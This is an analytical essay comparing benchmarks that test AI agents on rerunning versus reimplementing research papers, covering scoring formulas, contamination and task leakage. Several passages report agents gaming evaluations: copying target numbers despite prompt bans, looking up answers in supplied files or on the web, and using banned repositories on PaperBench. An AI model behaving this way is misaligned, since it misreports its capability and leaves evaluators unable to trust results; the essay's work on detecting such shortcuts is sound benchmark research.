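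The choice of models limits the conclusions further. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The experiment cost $4,835, or about $12 per run, and 78% of that was GPU time. They also chose a simple scaffold so that it wouldn't favor any one model. Both choices probably lowered the scores, given how much the scaffold changed results on CORE-Bench. The strongest agents of late 2026 would almost certainly reproduce more than 41% of the Run papers and more than 15% of the Reimplement papers.

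It is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap. The two stronger agents were less likely to write a method without checking it, which is the main failure when there is no code, so better models may gain more on Reimplement papers. Hans and Bilionis also got encouraging results from GPT-5.4 without the original code, but on only four papers and with a workflow that forced the agent to check its work.

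Missing code probably makes reproduction much harder. Every agent did worst without it, the strongest agent's success rate fell from 41% to 12%, and the failures are the kind one would expect when an agent has to build the method itself. The size of that fall is only a rough estimate of the effect, since it is based on one agent and 67 papers.

### Evidence from a conference-wide challenge

A far larger effort also mixed papers with and without code. Over 19 days in July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 public logbooks of their attempts, covering 2,226 papers.

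An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It found 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

*Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, required them to use the official repository where there was one and to attempt an independent reproduction where there was no usable code, data or weights. The challenge's totals combine both kinds of task, so we can't tell from them how much missing code lowers the success rate. However, Abid attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing materials and to tests on too small a scale.

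Even a breakdown by code release would have been hard to compare with RECLAIM. Participants chose their own papers and may have preferred ones with working code. The Hugging Face (2026) scoring rules gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a small-scale version. Participants could replace a closed model with a similar open one, unless the closed model was the paper's contribution. The papers averaged about 16 claims each, and fully reproducing a paper is much harder when every claim counts than when there is a single target.

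The challenge does show that access to both the paper and the code can expose errors that neither would reveal alone. One confirmed problem was a mismatch between the loss function in a paper's theory and the one in its implementation. Finding it required comparing the two, since an agent that only ran the code would have obtained the authors' number. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification, though, and Abid reports that some turned out to be wrong.

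### Evidence from social science

Two studies from 2026 offer a rough comparison in social science, and both tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI. Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the code, and Claude Code answered 93.4% of their questions correctly, while Codex CLI answered 62.1%. Kohler and colleagues withheld the code and gave agents the data and a description of the methods, with the results removed. For their three best agents, between 85% and 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as in the paper. Coefficients from their best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, were also within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values more than 80% of the time. Missing code may lower success by more than the ten points or so that these figures suggest, because the second standard is much looser. If a paper reports an effect of 0.50 with a standard error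 of 0.20, anything from 0.11 to 0.89 passes, whereas most of Alizadeh and colleagues' questions had a definite answer. The papers also come from different sets, though both teams chose results that people had already reproduced. The causes of failure are easier to compare. Codex CLI had trouble with packages and file paths in the first study, whereas Kohler and colleagues traced most errors to methods that the papers had not fully described.

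## When does one kind of task turn into the other?

A task's name describes what researchers give the agent, not what the agent does with it. An agent that has the authors' code can give up on it and write its own, or skip the computation and copy an answer from the files. An agent that has only the paper can find the authors' code online or remember it from training. In each case, researchers still report the benchmark score under the task's original name.

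### From rerunning to rewriting

When released code crashes, an agent can repair it, for example by installing an older library, and then run it. It can instead write a new program that computes the requested number. It is then reimplementing part of the paper, though it can still read the original code.

Claude Opus 4.5 both reran and reimplemented a paper's code on the CORE-Bench task about drug-sensitivity predictions. In OpenCode, it resolved a series of conflicts between package versions, fixed the parts of the paper's code that newer versions of R reject, ran the whole pipeline, and got the correct answer. In Claude Code, it couldn't compile one R package, so it wrote its own version of the pipeline, which prepared the data differently and gave the wrong answer.

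Nadgir and colleagues compared the two strategies across the logs of their runs on CORE-Bench v1.1:

| | Repaired the authors' code | Rewrote it from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 95.2% succeeded (269 cases) | 67.8% succeeded (59 cases) |
| The 26 capsules on which agents tried both | 96% succeeded | 68% succeeded |

If each case is a separate run, about 40 of the 334 successful runs on this rerun benchmark came from programs the agents wrote themselves, so roughly one success in eight was at least partly a reimplementation.

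The gap between the two success rates doesn't prove that rewriting is a bad strategy, because agents may rewrite mainly when a paper's code is hard to fix, and they might have failed on those papers anyway. But the gap is almost the same on the 26 capsules where agents tried both strategies, so differences between papers explain little of it.

However, that check doesn't rule out selection within a single paper. An agent often turns to rewriting because its repairs have failed, so the rewriting group may consist largely of runs that were already going badly. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on one paper, repairs work in 78. Of the other 22 agents, three keep trying repairs until they run out of time and 19 write their own programs, 13 of which give the right answer. The repair group has 78 successes in 81 runs (96%) and the rewriting group has 13 in 19 (68%). These rates match the observed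 ones, even though rewriting raised the number of successes in this example from 78 to 91. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to take agents whose first repairs had failed and randomly assign them to keep repairing or to rewrite.

The scaffold complicates the comparison too. Codex CLI repaired the code directly 82% of the time, compared with only 49% for CORE-Agent, which also had problems unrelated to rewriting, such as ending runs early.

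Still, rewriting probably causes some failures, because a new program can easily omit a detail that determines the result. One CORE-Bench question requires a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data at random. The original script sets the random seed at the very beginning, so an agent that runs only the bootstrap part draws different samples and gets a different p-value with the same method. That p-value could be perfectly good in a reimplementation task, but CORE-Bench can count it as wrong because the target is the original code's output.

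### Rules about changing the code

CORE-Bench doesn't penalize agents for rewriting code. When Nadgir and colleagues reviewed the logs, they judged separately whether the agent had followed the right process and whether it had computed the answer correctly. Some agents computed the right number with short scripts they wrote to avoid running the whole codebase, and the researchers still counted these as successes. A correct answer on v1.1 is therefore good evidence that the agent computed the number, but weaker evidence that the paper's code still runs.

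Their experiment with human participants had a stricter rule. The prompt required the agent to reproduce the result only by running the paper's code, without modifying any script's scientific logic. The agent could change library versions, file paths, outdated function calls, configuration variables and runtime arguments. If it was still stuck on the same error after two or three attempts, it had to stop and ask.

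This rule can be hard to apply because a configuration variable can be part of the science. In the leaf repository, the cap of ten on the species weights might be one line in a settings file, but changing it to 100 produces a different method. Leaving the settings alone can also be a mistake. In one session, the agent ran the models with the repository's hyperparameters, and the participant had to remind it that the goal was to reproduce the paper's result.

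An agent can also write new code without changing the science. On the drug-sensitivity task, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode couldn't install a required package, so it wrote a small substitute that defined only the component needed to load the data. It then ran the authors' full pipeline and got the right answer. This was still a rerun, because the authors' code did all the scientific work.

RECLAIM judges a change by its effect on the measured quantity. Salunkhe and colleagues let agents reach the target by any faithful route. They found that successful agents that patched released code disclosed the patch and showed that it didn't alter the graded computation. On one paper, the paper's scoring program ran out of memory, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another, the same model replaced a package with a port (a version adapted to a different system)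 without checking that the two behaved alike, and the judge disqualified the run. The RECLAIM rubric gives an unchecked reimplementation 4 points out of 10, too few to count as a reproduction.

This seems a better rule than a ban on certain kinds of edits, because it depends on whether the program still measures the same thing. But an agent can only make the comparison if some part of the original program runs, or if the paper reports an intermediate value to check against.

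### From rerunning to looking up the answer

A repository can contain the authors' results as well as their code, which lets an agent answer a question without running the code. Nadgir and colleagues found that this was possible in 20 of the 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks. One task asked how many methodological counter-arguments the defenders of a disputed study had made. The supplied data had a column that marked these arguments, so an agent could count the marked rows.

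Another question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the label without drawing the plot, because the plotting library matplotlib assigns colors in a fixed order that starts with blue.

To find such tasks, the researchers had a language model search the logs for answers that came from a value that existed before the run, or from a trivial operation on one, such as filtering and counting. They also read logs by hand. They treated a shortcut as a fault in the task, even when the agent had also run the code properly. Many tasks have several questions, so the researchers could sometimes remove or reword only the affected question. Otherwise, they dropped the task.

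The difference between computing an answer and looking it up is a matter of degree. Counting rows is a computation, and so is the short script that the researchers accept as a legitimate answer. They differ in how much of the paper's analysis the agent must do to get from the supplied file to the answer. Counting marked rows requires none of it, while a script that refits a model to the raw data repeats the important part.

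Nadgir and colleagues say these problems went unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to exploit them. That explains the grading errors better than it explains the shortcuts, because an agent can count rows in a table without installing the paper's software. Perhaps the weaker agents spent their whole budget on installation and never looked for a shortcut. Either way, a low score doesn't show that a task has no shortcut. Scores stayed near the maximum after the corrections, so the strongest agents evidently didn't depend on the shortcuts.

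Removing leaky tasks doesn't stop agents from looking for answers elsewhere. Agents on v1.1 had full web access. In the PyTorch classifier task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. The grader marked this wrong, but it would have accepted the right number from the same search.

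The paper can also contain the answer. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark based on astrophysics papers, researchers mask the key values in each manuscript. When they left the values in, some agents' scores rose by 15 to 20% or more because the agents copied numbers instead of computing them, even though the prompt forbade copying.

### From reimplementing to reusing the authors' code

PaperBench agents can browse the web, and the original code for almost all 20 papers is public. The benchmark therefore forbids agents to use or view that code. PaperBench aims to measure whether an agent can build complex experiments from scratch, and it notes that CORE-Bench already covers the use of existing research code. Each paper has its own list of banned sites, which includes the original repository and any other replication online.

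After each run, a simple program searches the agent's log for banned addresses and saves a few lines of context around each match. A person then decides whether the agent used the site. The researchers found violations in 10 of their 646 runs (1.5%) and set those scores to zero.

In the paper-by-paper results, six of the ten violations were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o, all low scorers. The researchers disqualified no runs by o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two papers on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error, accounted for six of the ten violations.

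The true number of violations could be higher, because a text search for the listed addresses would miss a copy of the repository at a different address or a software package that includes the method. Copying wouldn't earn an agent full marks, though. According to Starace and colleagues, the papers' original codebases are often incomplete or contain bugs, and they lack the reproduce.sh script that PaperBench requires.

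### Code that the model has already seen

Banning websites doesn't help if the model saw the code in training. Researchers call it contamination when a paper's code or results are in a model's training data. In April 2025, Starace and colleagues thought contamination most likely didn't affect the models of the time, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could inflate the scores of future models. The papers date from 2024, so the models of late 2026 have probably had the chance to train on their code.

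The fact that a model could have seen a solution in training doesn't prove that it benefited. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) warns that claims about contamination often combine separate questions that need different evidence, one of which is whether the solutions were available for training. Its main example is SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Another team had found that models were much better at naming the right file for SWE-bench bugs than for bugs outside the benchmark. Memorization could explain this, but so could differences in the bugs' length, complexity or source projects. A fairer test compares benchmark problems with similar problems from the same project. For papers, the equivalent would be comparing a paper whose code is public with a similar one whose code isn't, which is difficult because no two papers describe the same work.

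Researchers have measured parts of the problem in three ways:

- **Remembered answers.** The *ReplicationBench* team took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess every answer. The researchers concluded that leakage wasn't a concern, but cautioned that the success rate of guessing isn't a strict upper limit on contamination. An agent could remember how to write a method without remembering the published number.
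- **Copied code.** In *RecreationWorld* (2026), agents rebuild existing programs, and researchers compare each version with the original line by line, ignoring comments and standard boilerplate. They found little overlap. But this method can't detect remembered code if the agent has renamed the variables or reorganized the steps.
- **Exposure in training.** *BenchChecker* (2026) introduces a tool that estimates whether a model's training data included a given repository. Its developers ran it on 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, when there was little overlap with the training periods of the three models they tested. The tool still flagged between 68 and 82 repositories per model at the 5% significance level, where chance alone should flag about 29 at most.

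None of these studies measures how many points contamination adds to a PaperBench score. A direct estimate would require scores for the same model trained with and without the code, which only the model's developer could easily arrange.

*BenchChecker* concludes that testing agents on papers newer than the model reduces the risk without removing it, because new repositories reuse older code, structure and documentation. This also happens in machine learning, where PaperRepro took most of its first drafts from the code of earlier work when it reimplemented recent papers. Papers also don't stay newer than the models being tested. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from the latest conferences, yet all four models in their own experiment were newer than the papers.

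Another remedy is to choose papers whose authors never released code, as in RECLAIM's Reimplement tier. No official implementation exists for the model to have memorized, although someone else may have written an unofficial one. This protection can also weaken over time. Salunkhe and colleagues have published the graded records of their runs, including the 13 successful reimplementations of papers without code, and later models could train on those records.

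RECLAIM's tools also make it harder to search for code, because agents have no general web search and can open only addresses they already know or can work out. For papers with released code, Salunkhe and colleagues add that a setup the agent remembers often won't work, since their machines seldom match the authors' hardware and software.

### Borderline cases

Every reimplementation uses some existing code, for example a library like PyTorch. An agent is still reimplementing the paper if it writes the component that carries the paper's main idea. If that component is provided, the agent is running someone else's implementation, however much code it writes around it. One way to tell is to go through the program component by component, as Li and colleagues' PaperRepro does when it decides what to reuse, adapt or write anew.

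**A third party's version of the method.** Suppose a student has reimplemented the leaf paper and posted the code, and the agent downloads and runs it. The agent is rerunning the student's code, which PaperBench bans along with the authors' repository. The result is still evidence about the paper, because the student's code is independent of the authors' mistakes, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can implement the method.

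**A method since added to a standard library.** Suppose an image library now offers capped species weights as an option, and the agent switches it on. If the task is to reimplement the leaf paper, this is reuse, because that one setting supplies the paper's whole contribution. If the task is to reimplement a later paper that uses capped weights only for its baseline, the agent is still reimplementing, just as it would be if it used the library's standard loss function. A list of banned packages would therefore have to differ from paper to paper.

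When a release has an evaluation script but no training code, the kind of task depends on whether the trained weights were also released. With the weights, the agent can evaluate the original model, which is a rerun. This checks the reported accuracy but not the training that produced it. Without them, the agent has to write the training code, so the task is a reimplementation. The script still shows which test photographs to use and how to compute the score, so a mismatch is less likely to come from measuring the wrong thing. The RECLAIM rubric also covers the opposite case, where the evaluation is missing. An agent that had to reconstruct it in good faith, ran all of it and openly reported a different result gets 5 points, one more than for an unchecked reimplementation.

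**Code for the authors' previous paper.** PaperBench bans the authors' repository for the paper being tested and other replications of it, but not the authors' earlier code. PaperRepro depends on reusing such code, and keeps components unchanged where it can because adapting them can introduce errors. Using the earlier code counts as reimplementation as long as the agent writes what is new in the later paper. The amount left to write varies widely. If the leaf authors' previous repository already has the data loading, the model and the training loop, the agent may need to add only the function that computes the weights. The task is then much closer to an AutoExperiment task with one function missing than to a PaperBench task that starts from an empty folder.

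## Why can scores on the two kinds of task not be compared?

Scores on CORE-Bench, PaperBench and RECLAIM come from different formulas, applied to different papers under different rules. A score of 41% on CORE-Bench means the agent answered every question correctly for 41% of the papers. On PaperBench, it means the agent met, on average, 41% of the weighted requirements for each paper, and it may not have finished any paper. On RECLAIM, it means the agent recovered one chosen result in 41% of the papers.

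### Three formulas

Each measure gives every paper a value between 0 and 1 and averages those values over the N papers in the benchmark. The measures differ in how they calculate a paper's value.

Task accuracy, the CORE-Bench measure, multiplies:

task accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ)

Each a is 1 if the agent answered that question correctly and 0 if it didn't. A single 0 makes the whole product 0.

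The replication score, the PaperBench measure, adds:

replication score = (1/N) × Σ (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₘgₘ)

Each g is 1 if the submission meets that rubric item and 0 if it doesn't. W is the item's share of the paper's total weight, so the W values for one paper add up to 1. W equals the item's share of its branch times the branch's share of the paper. In the small leaf rubric, the item about capping the weight at ten had a quarter of its branch's weight, and the branch had half of the paper's, so W was 1/8.

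The reproduction rate, the RECLAIM measure, looks at one result per paper:

reproduction rate = (1/N) × Σ r

Here r is 1 if the LLM judge gave the run at least 8 points out of 10, and 0 otherwise.

### One run scored three ways

A longer version of the leaf paper might report five numbers, each from its own experiment. An agent could write correct code for all five experiments, run them all and match four of the numbers.

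| Measure | What happens to the run | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | One wrong answer fails the task | 0% |
| Replication score | The run loses only the weight of the missed number | 93% |
| Reproduction rate | The result depends on which number the testers chose | 100% or 0% |

The 93% score comes from giving code, execution and results a third of the rubric's weight each and counting the five numbers equally. The score would be 90% if results carried half the weight, and 80% if the rubric covered only results.

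Under the RECLAIM measure, a run that misses the chosen number gets at most 7 points from the judge, which counts as a failure, even if it carried out the right experiment soundly. If the testers choose a claim with several parts, Salunkhe and colleagues also give at most 7 points to a run that establishes all but one of them, so that run fails too.

These measures can also rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose the testers chose the fifth number, which the first agent missed. A second agent ignores the other four experiments and reproduces only the fifth. The second agent has a reproduction rate of 100%, compared with 0% for the first, but a replication score of 20%, compared with 93% for the first.

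On the same papers and the same items, a weighted share can never be lower than an all-or-nothing share. Both count a perfect paper as 1, but the all-or-nothing share counts every other paper as 0, while the weighted share can give it partial credit. The gap can be large. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the authors' code, Claude Code answered 93% of the questions correctly but, in the same runs, got only 78% of the papers entirely right. For Codex CLI the figures, also from the same runs, were 62% and 36%.

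All-or-nothing scoring would give every model tested on PaperBench a task accuracy of 0%, hiding the differences between them. In the paper-by-paper results that Starace and colleagues published, the best single attempt scored 68%, so no model completed a paper.

GPT-4o solved 21.5% of CORE-Bench's Hard tasks and had a replication score of 4.1% on PaperBench. This fivefold difference comes from the scoring rules as well as the tasks, so it doesn't show that reimplementing a paper is five times as hard as rerunning it. Under CORE-Bench's rule, which gives no partial credit, GPT-4o would have scored 0% on PaperBench, and partial credit could only have raised its score on CORE-Bench.

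### Other differences between the benchmarks

The choice of papers raises scores on CORE-Bench, because the researchers kept only papers whose code they had already run. Siegel and colleagues say they wanted high accuracy to be attainable, and compare their criteria to those of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that people have confirmed to be solvable. Starace and colleagues also raised scores by excluding papers that were too vague to implement, but they lowered them by requiring each paper to have at least one substantial experiment that takes real engineering to replicate.

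Salunkhe and colleagues did not check that anyone could reproduce the papers' results, so some targets may be impossible to reach. But for each paper, they chose the experiment that supports its claim with the fewest resources, which makes the tasks easier.

Even within one benchmark, the score depends on the mix of papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of RECLAIM, whose three tiers are equal in size. Weighting its success rate on each tier by how common that kind of paper is at the conference gives about 30%.

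CORE-Bench checks the agent's answers against the output of the paper's code, so a mistake in the paper can't lower the agent's score. PaperBench and RECLAIM check the agent's results against the paper's claims. This lowers scores, because an agent can do everything right and still miss a number that was wrong or came from a lucky run. Showing the agent the target number raises scores, because the agent can keep adjusting its program until it matches the number, or simply copy it. Kohler and colleagues hide the results because agents in early versions of their system often copied them.

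A score of 100% means different things on different benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, researchers obtained every answer themselves, and one agent has since scored 100% on the corrected version. On PaperBench, the best human attempts reached 41.4%, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to score 100%. An agent that scores 41% has therefore roughly matched the best human attempts on PaperBench, but on CORE-Bench it has failed more than half of the tasks, all of which people completed. For RECLAIM, the highest attainable score is unknown because no person has tried to reproduce the 100 results under the same conditions.

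A limit on time or money can only lower a score. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues stopped an agent after two hours or $4 of model use per task. A 12-hour attempt by o1 on one PaperBench paper cost $400 on average, a hundred times as much. PaperBench has no official limit, and Starace and colleagues only encourage testers to report what they allowed, so two PaperBench scores can differ just because the testers set different limits.

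Time and spending limits seem to have made little difference for the models of 2024 and 2025, because giving o1 more time or GPT-4o a higher spending cap did not raise scores by much. Limits may matter more for newer agents, which keep working for longer, and most of Claude Code's failures on CORE-Bench v1.1 were timeouts.

**Grader.** An LLM judge's mistakes pull rubric scores towards the middle. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad items and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a submission that deserves 20% gets 26%, and one that deserves 80% gets 74%. When a grader compares numbers under all-or-nothing scoring, one wrongly rejected answer fails the whole task. If such a grader wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, a perfect agent would pass only 59% of tasks with five questions.

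The grader also tends to vary with the kind of task, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kohler and colleagues list ten earlier systems for reproducing papers. The three that relied only on comparing numbers all gave the agent the paper's code. The four machine learning systems that withheld the code all used an LLM judge, and one of them added numerical checks.

Kohler and colleagues show that reimplementations can also be graded by numbers alone. They compare each cell of a paper's tables with the agent's version and give an A for a difference of up to 2%, a B for up to 20%, and so on down to an F when the agent produced no number. They then average the grades over each table and each paper.

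The scaffold can raise or lower a score by more than many of the differences between models. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's replication score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which reversed the order of the two models. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent.

Even agents with equal scores can have different abilities. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

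### Two scores from one benchmark

Scores on PaperBench and its code-only variant should be the most likely to agree, because the two share the same papers and code items.

They agree only loosely. For o1, Starace and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.48, on a scale where 1 means that the two scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other can account for, which here is 23%. Their fitted line is:

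full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

At o1's average code-only score of 43.4%, the line gives a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 actually scored. At a code-only score of 74%, like those of the best systems in 2025 and 2026, it gives about 38%. The 38% is only a rough estimate, because the line describes one model from 2024 and newer agents may be better at running the code they write.

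One likely reason for the weak correlation is that the rubrics differ so much. Code accounts for 126 of the 1,963 lowest-level items in the rubric for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, and for 872 of the 921 in the rubric for a paper on predicting what a language model will forget. If every item counted equally, an agent that wrote perfect code for both papers but never ran it would score 6% on the first and 95% on the second. The real weights reflect importance rather than the number of items, so the true difference is probably smaller, but the same code-only score can still lead to very different full scores.

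The code score is also the less certain of the two, because PaperBench's judge is least accurate on code items. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same repository as one that reproduced the paper's number, so only checking the run can distinguish them. Outsiders often cannot make this check. In the survey's collection, 83% of systems release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and records of execution.

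### The argument for one ladder of difficulty

Even given all these differences, one could still argue that the two kinds of task belong on one scale. The main argument comes from Siegel and colleagues, who hold that reproducing existing research is easier than doing new research, partly because new research often requires reproducing earlier baselines. They therefore see CORE-Bench as a necessary step towards agents that can do research themselves.

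Siegel and colleagues were writing about new research, but their argument extends to reimplementation. An agent that can't get a finished program to run seems unlikely to write one from scratch and get that to run. Rerunning would then be an easier first step toward reimplementing, and no agent could reimplement a paper whose code it couldn't rerun. Scores on the two tasks would be related in a useful way, though still not interchangeable.

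The argument wrongly assumes that reimplementing a paper requires every skill that rerunning it does. Someone who reimplements a paper can choose the language they know best and library versions that work on their machine, and they never have to repair another person's old code. The agent that ran out of money looking for the right version of network-diffusion had that problem only because the paper's script depended on that library. An agent writing its own epidemic simulation could have used the newest version or no such library.

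Kohler and colleagues' study is a large-scale example. Of its 48 social-science papers, 56% had analysis code mainly in Stata, a commercial statistics program, 27% mainly in R, and none mainly in Python. The papers' code packages averaged 5,599 lines, none of which the agents saw. The agents wrote their own analyses in Python and recovered most of the published results, without needing a Stata licence or a working set of old R packages. Both are obstacles for an agent that has to rerun the code. Siegel and colleagues found that agents did much better on Python papers than on R papers, partly because R packages took longer to install.

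Released files also make some mistakes possible that can't happen without them, such as evaluating the wrong set of weights. And agents on CORE-Bench v1.1 sometimes wrote their own version of an analysis after failing to repair the paper's code. They got the right answer in about two thirds of those cases, which shouldn't happen if reimplementing were simply a harder version of rerunning.

Reimplementing a paper also takes understanding that rerunning its code doesn't. An agent can rerun the leaf paper's code without knowing what the species weights are for, but it can't write the weighting function without knowing that. So each task requires some skills that the other doesn't.

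The ladder view is right about several things, though. Both tasks require many of the same skills, such as installing software, reading error messages, managing long runs and finding the right number in the output. A PaperBench submission ends with a kind of rerun, since the agent's script has to work on a machine the agent has never used. Reimplementing is also harder on average, as every agent on RECLAIM did worst on the papers without code. The point about baselines is sound too, because researchers who build on earlier work often have to run other people's programs as comparisons.

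Ranking the two kinds of task by difficulty is roughly right on average, but the ranking doesn't hold for every paper, so we can't use it to infer an agent's score on one kind of task from its score on the other.

### Does one ranking predict the other?

Even if percentages on the two kinds of task mean different things, the models might rank in the same order on both. A buyer who wants the best model for reimplementing papers could then use a leaderboard for rerunning code.

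At the top of CORE-Bench there is no longer much of an order to carry over. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell its best models apart and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied. They measure it with an index between 0 and 1:

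index = exp(−(gap / noise)²)

The gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, and the noise is the standard error of that difference. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the noise is calculated as though each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks.

On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best score is 100% and the fifth-best is 97.4%. That gap of 2.6 points is smaller than the noise, which is about 6.3 points with 39 tasks. The saturation index is 0.85, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. The top scores are so close that any agreement or disagreement with a PaperBench ranking would be mostly due to chance.

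RECLAIM allows a better test because the same four agents attempted both kinds of task with the same scaffold and judge. Salunkhe and colleagues report the reproduction rate and the judge's average score out of 10, which gives credit for partial success.

| Agent | Run papers: rate | Run papers: average score | Reimplement papers: rate | Reimplement papers: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 5.29 | 12% | 4.64 |
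| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 5.47 | 15% | 3.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 3.91 | 6% | 3.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 3.09 | 6% | 2.70 |

The same two agents do best on both Run papers and Reimplement papers, but which of them comes first depends on the group of papers and the scoring formula. By reproduction rate, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads on Run papers and Muse Spark 1.2 leads on Reimplement papers. Ranking by average score reverses their order in both groups.

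This is weak evidence that rankings carry over. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, and four of those either match a given order or differ from it by one swap of neighbors. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree this well about one time in six. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent once per paper and don't rank agents with close results, such as the top two.

OpenAI's models give a looser comparison. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.2 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and GPT-5.1 scored 87.2%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialized for coding, scored higher on PaperBench than all of the company's earlier models. The newer generation did better on both benchmarks, but it would on nearly any coding test, and the CORE-Bench scores are only three tasks apart. These results don't show that either benchmark can predict which of two current rival models is better at the other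 task.

### Where reports mix the scores

Researchers have already compared results that measure different things. The ReproAgent paper compared its code-only scores with older scores from the full PaperBench. Siegel and colleagues cited Raff's failed reimplementations as evidence that released code often fails to reproduce results, although reimplementing a paper does not test its released code.

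Salunkhe and colleagues make a similar comparison more carefully. They report an F1 score of 0.82 for their judge and mention 0.83 for PaperBench's, but they note that PaperBench's score is for verdicts on individual rubric items. Their own is for verdicts on whether a whole run reproduced its target. A judge can be wrong about many items and still give a paper roughly the right replication score, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but a wrong verdict on a whole run always changes the count of reproduced papers. The nearly equal F1 scores therefore don't show that the two benchmarks are equally reliable.

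Confusing the two kinds of score could matter most in safety evaluation. Several AI companies have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once models can do a large part of AI research by themselves. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Siegel and colleagues present CORE-Bench as a first step towards research agents, and Salunkhe and colleagues connect RECLAIM to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. The three teams thus offer scores on incompatible scales as evidence of how well AI can do AI research.

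An evaluator might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can "reproduce 80% of papers". The best agents scored above 80% on CORE-Bench in 2025, but the best human attempts on PaperBench reached only about half that score. The threshold is unclear until the evaluator names the benchmark, the scaffold and the scoring formula.

Kohler and colleagues' list of earlier systems is a safer model for a side-by-side comparison. It shows whether each system gives the agent the code, whether it uses new data and how it grades the results, but omits the scores.

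### A study that would allow a comparison

To measure how much the original code helps an agent, researchers would have to give the same agent the same papers both with and without the code, and keep everything else the same. Kohler and colleagues come closest to this. Other researchers had already confirmed that the results of all 48 papers were fully reproducible, so an agent can't have failed just because a result was impossible to reproduce. But their study has no second set of runs in which the same agents receive the code.

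A comparison would need papers whose code people have rerun and found to reproduce the published number. Otherwise an agent working from the paper and an agent working from the code would be trying to reach different numbers. Researchers would also want papers newer than the models' training data. Kohler and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before the models' knowledge cutoff in August 2025 and five after it.

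The researchers would choose one or more target numbers in advance and delete them from the paper and the released files in both conditions. The tolerance needs more care than in CORE-Bench. Rerunning a script with a fixed random seed gives the same answer every time, but a correct reimplementation draws different random numbers and gets a slightly different result. To be fair to both conditions, researchers should run the original code with many different seeds and set the tolerance from the spread of the results.

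A program would compare the numbers, and a separate check would confirm that the agent computed them. Kohler and colleagues already do both. They search each run's log for forbidden files and addresses, and look for results the agent typed into its script instead of calculating.

Both conditions would have the same generous limit on time and compute, and researchers would report how much the agents used. Each condition would also need several runs per paper, because results vary a lot between attempts. On one PaperBench paper, o1 scored 45%, 23% and 10% in three runs with the same scaffold.

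Every paper would then fall into one of four groups. Here is an invented result for 34 papers, counting a paper as a success if the agent matches the target in most of its runs:

| | Success without code | Failure without code |
|---|---|---|
| **Success with code** | 4 | 10 |
| **Failure with code** | 1 | 19 |

The agent succeeds on 14 papers with the code and 5 without it. The 23 papers with the same outcome in both conditions give no evidence about whether the code helps. Of the other 11, the agent succeeds on 10 only with the code and on 1 only without it. If the code made no difference, each of the 11 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

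The bottom-left group, which contains a single paper, would also test the ladder argument. If reimplementing a paper required every skill that rerunning it does, papers would fall in that group only by chance, however much the agent improved. Many papers there would mean that old code sometimes hinders the agent.

Even this study wouldn't provide a way to convert a PaperBench score into a CORE-Bench score. PaperBench partly measures whether an agent can work out which of a paper's experiments matter, but in this study the researchers choose the target. The study would also compare running a method with writing it only for papers whose code already works, so it couldn't show how agents do on papers without released code.
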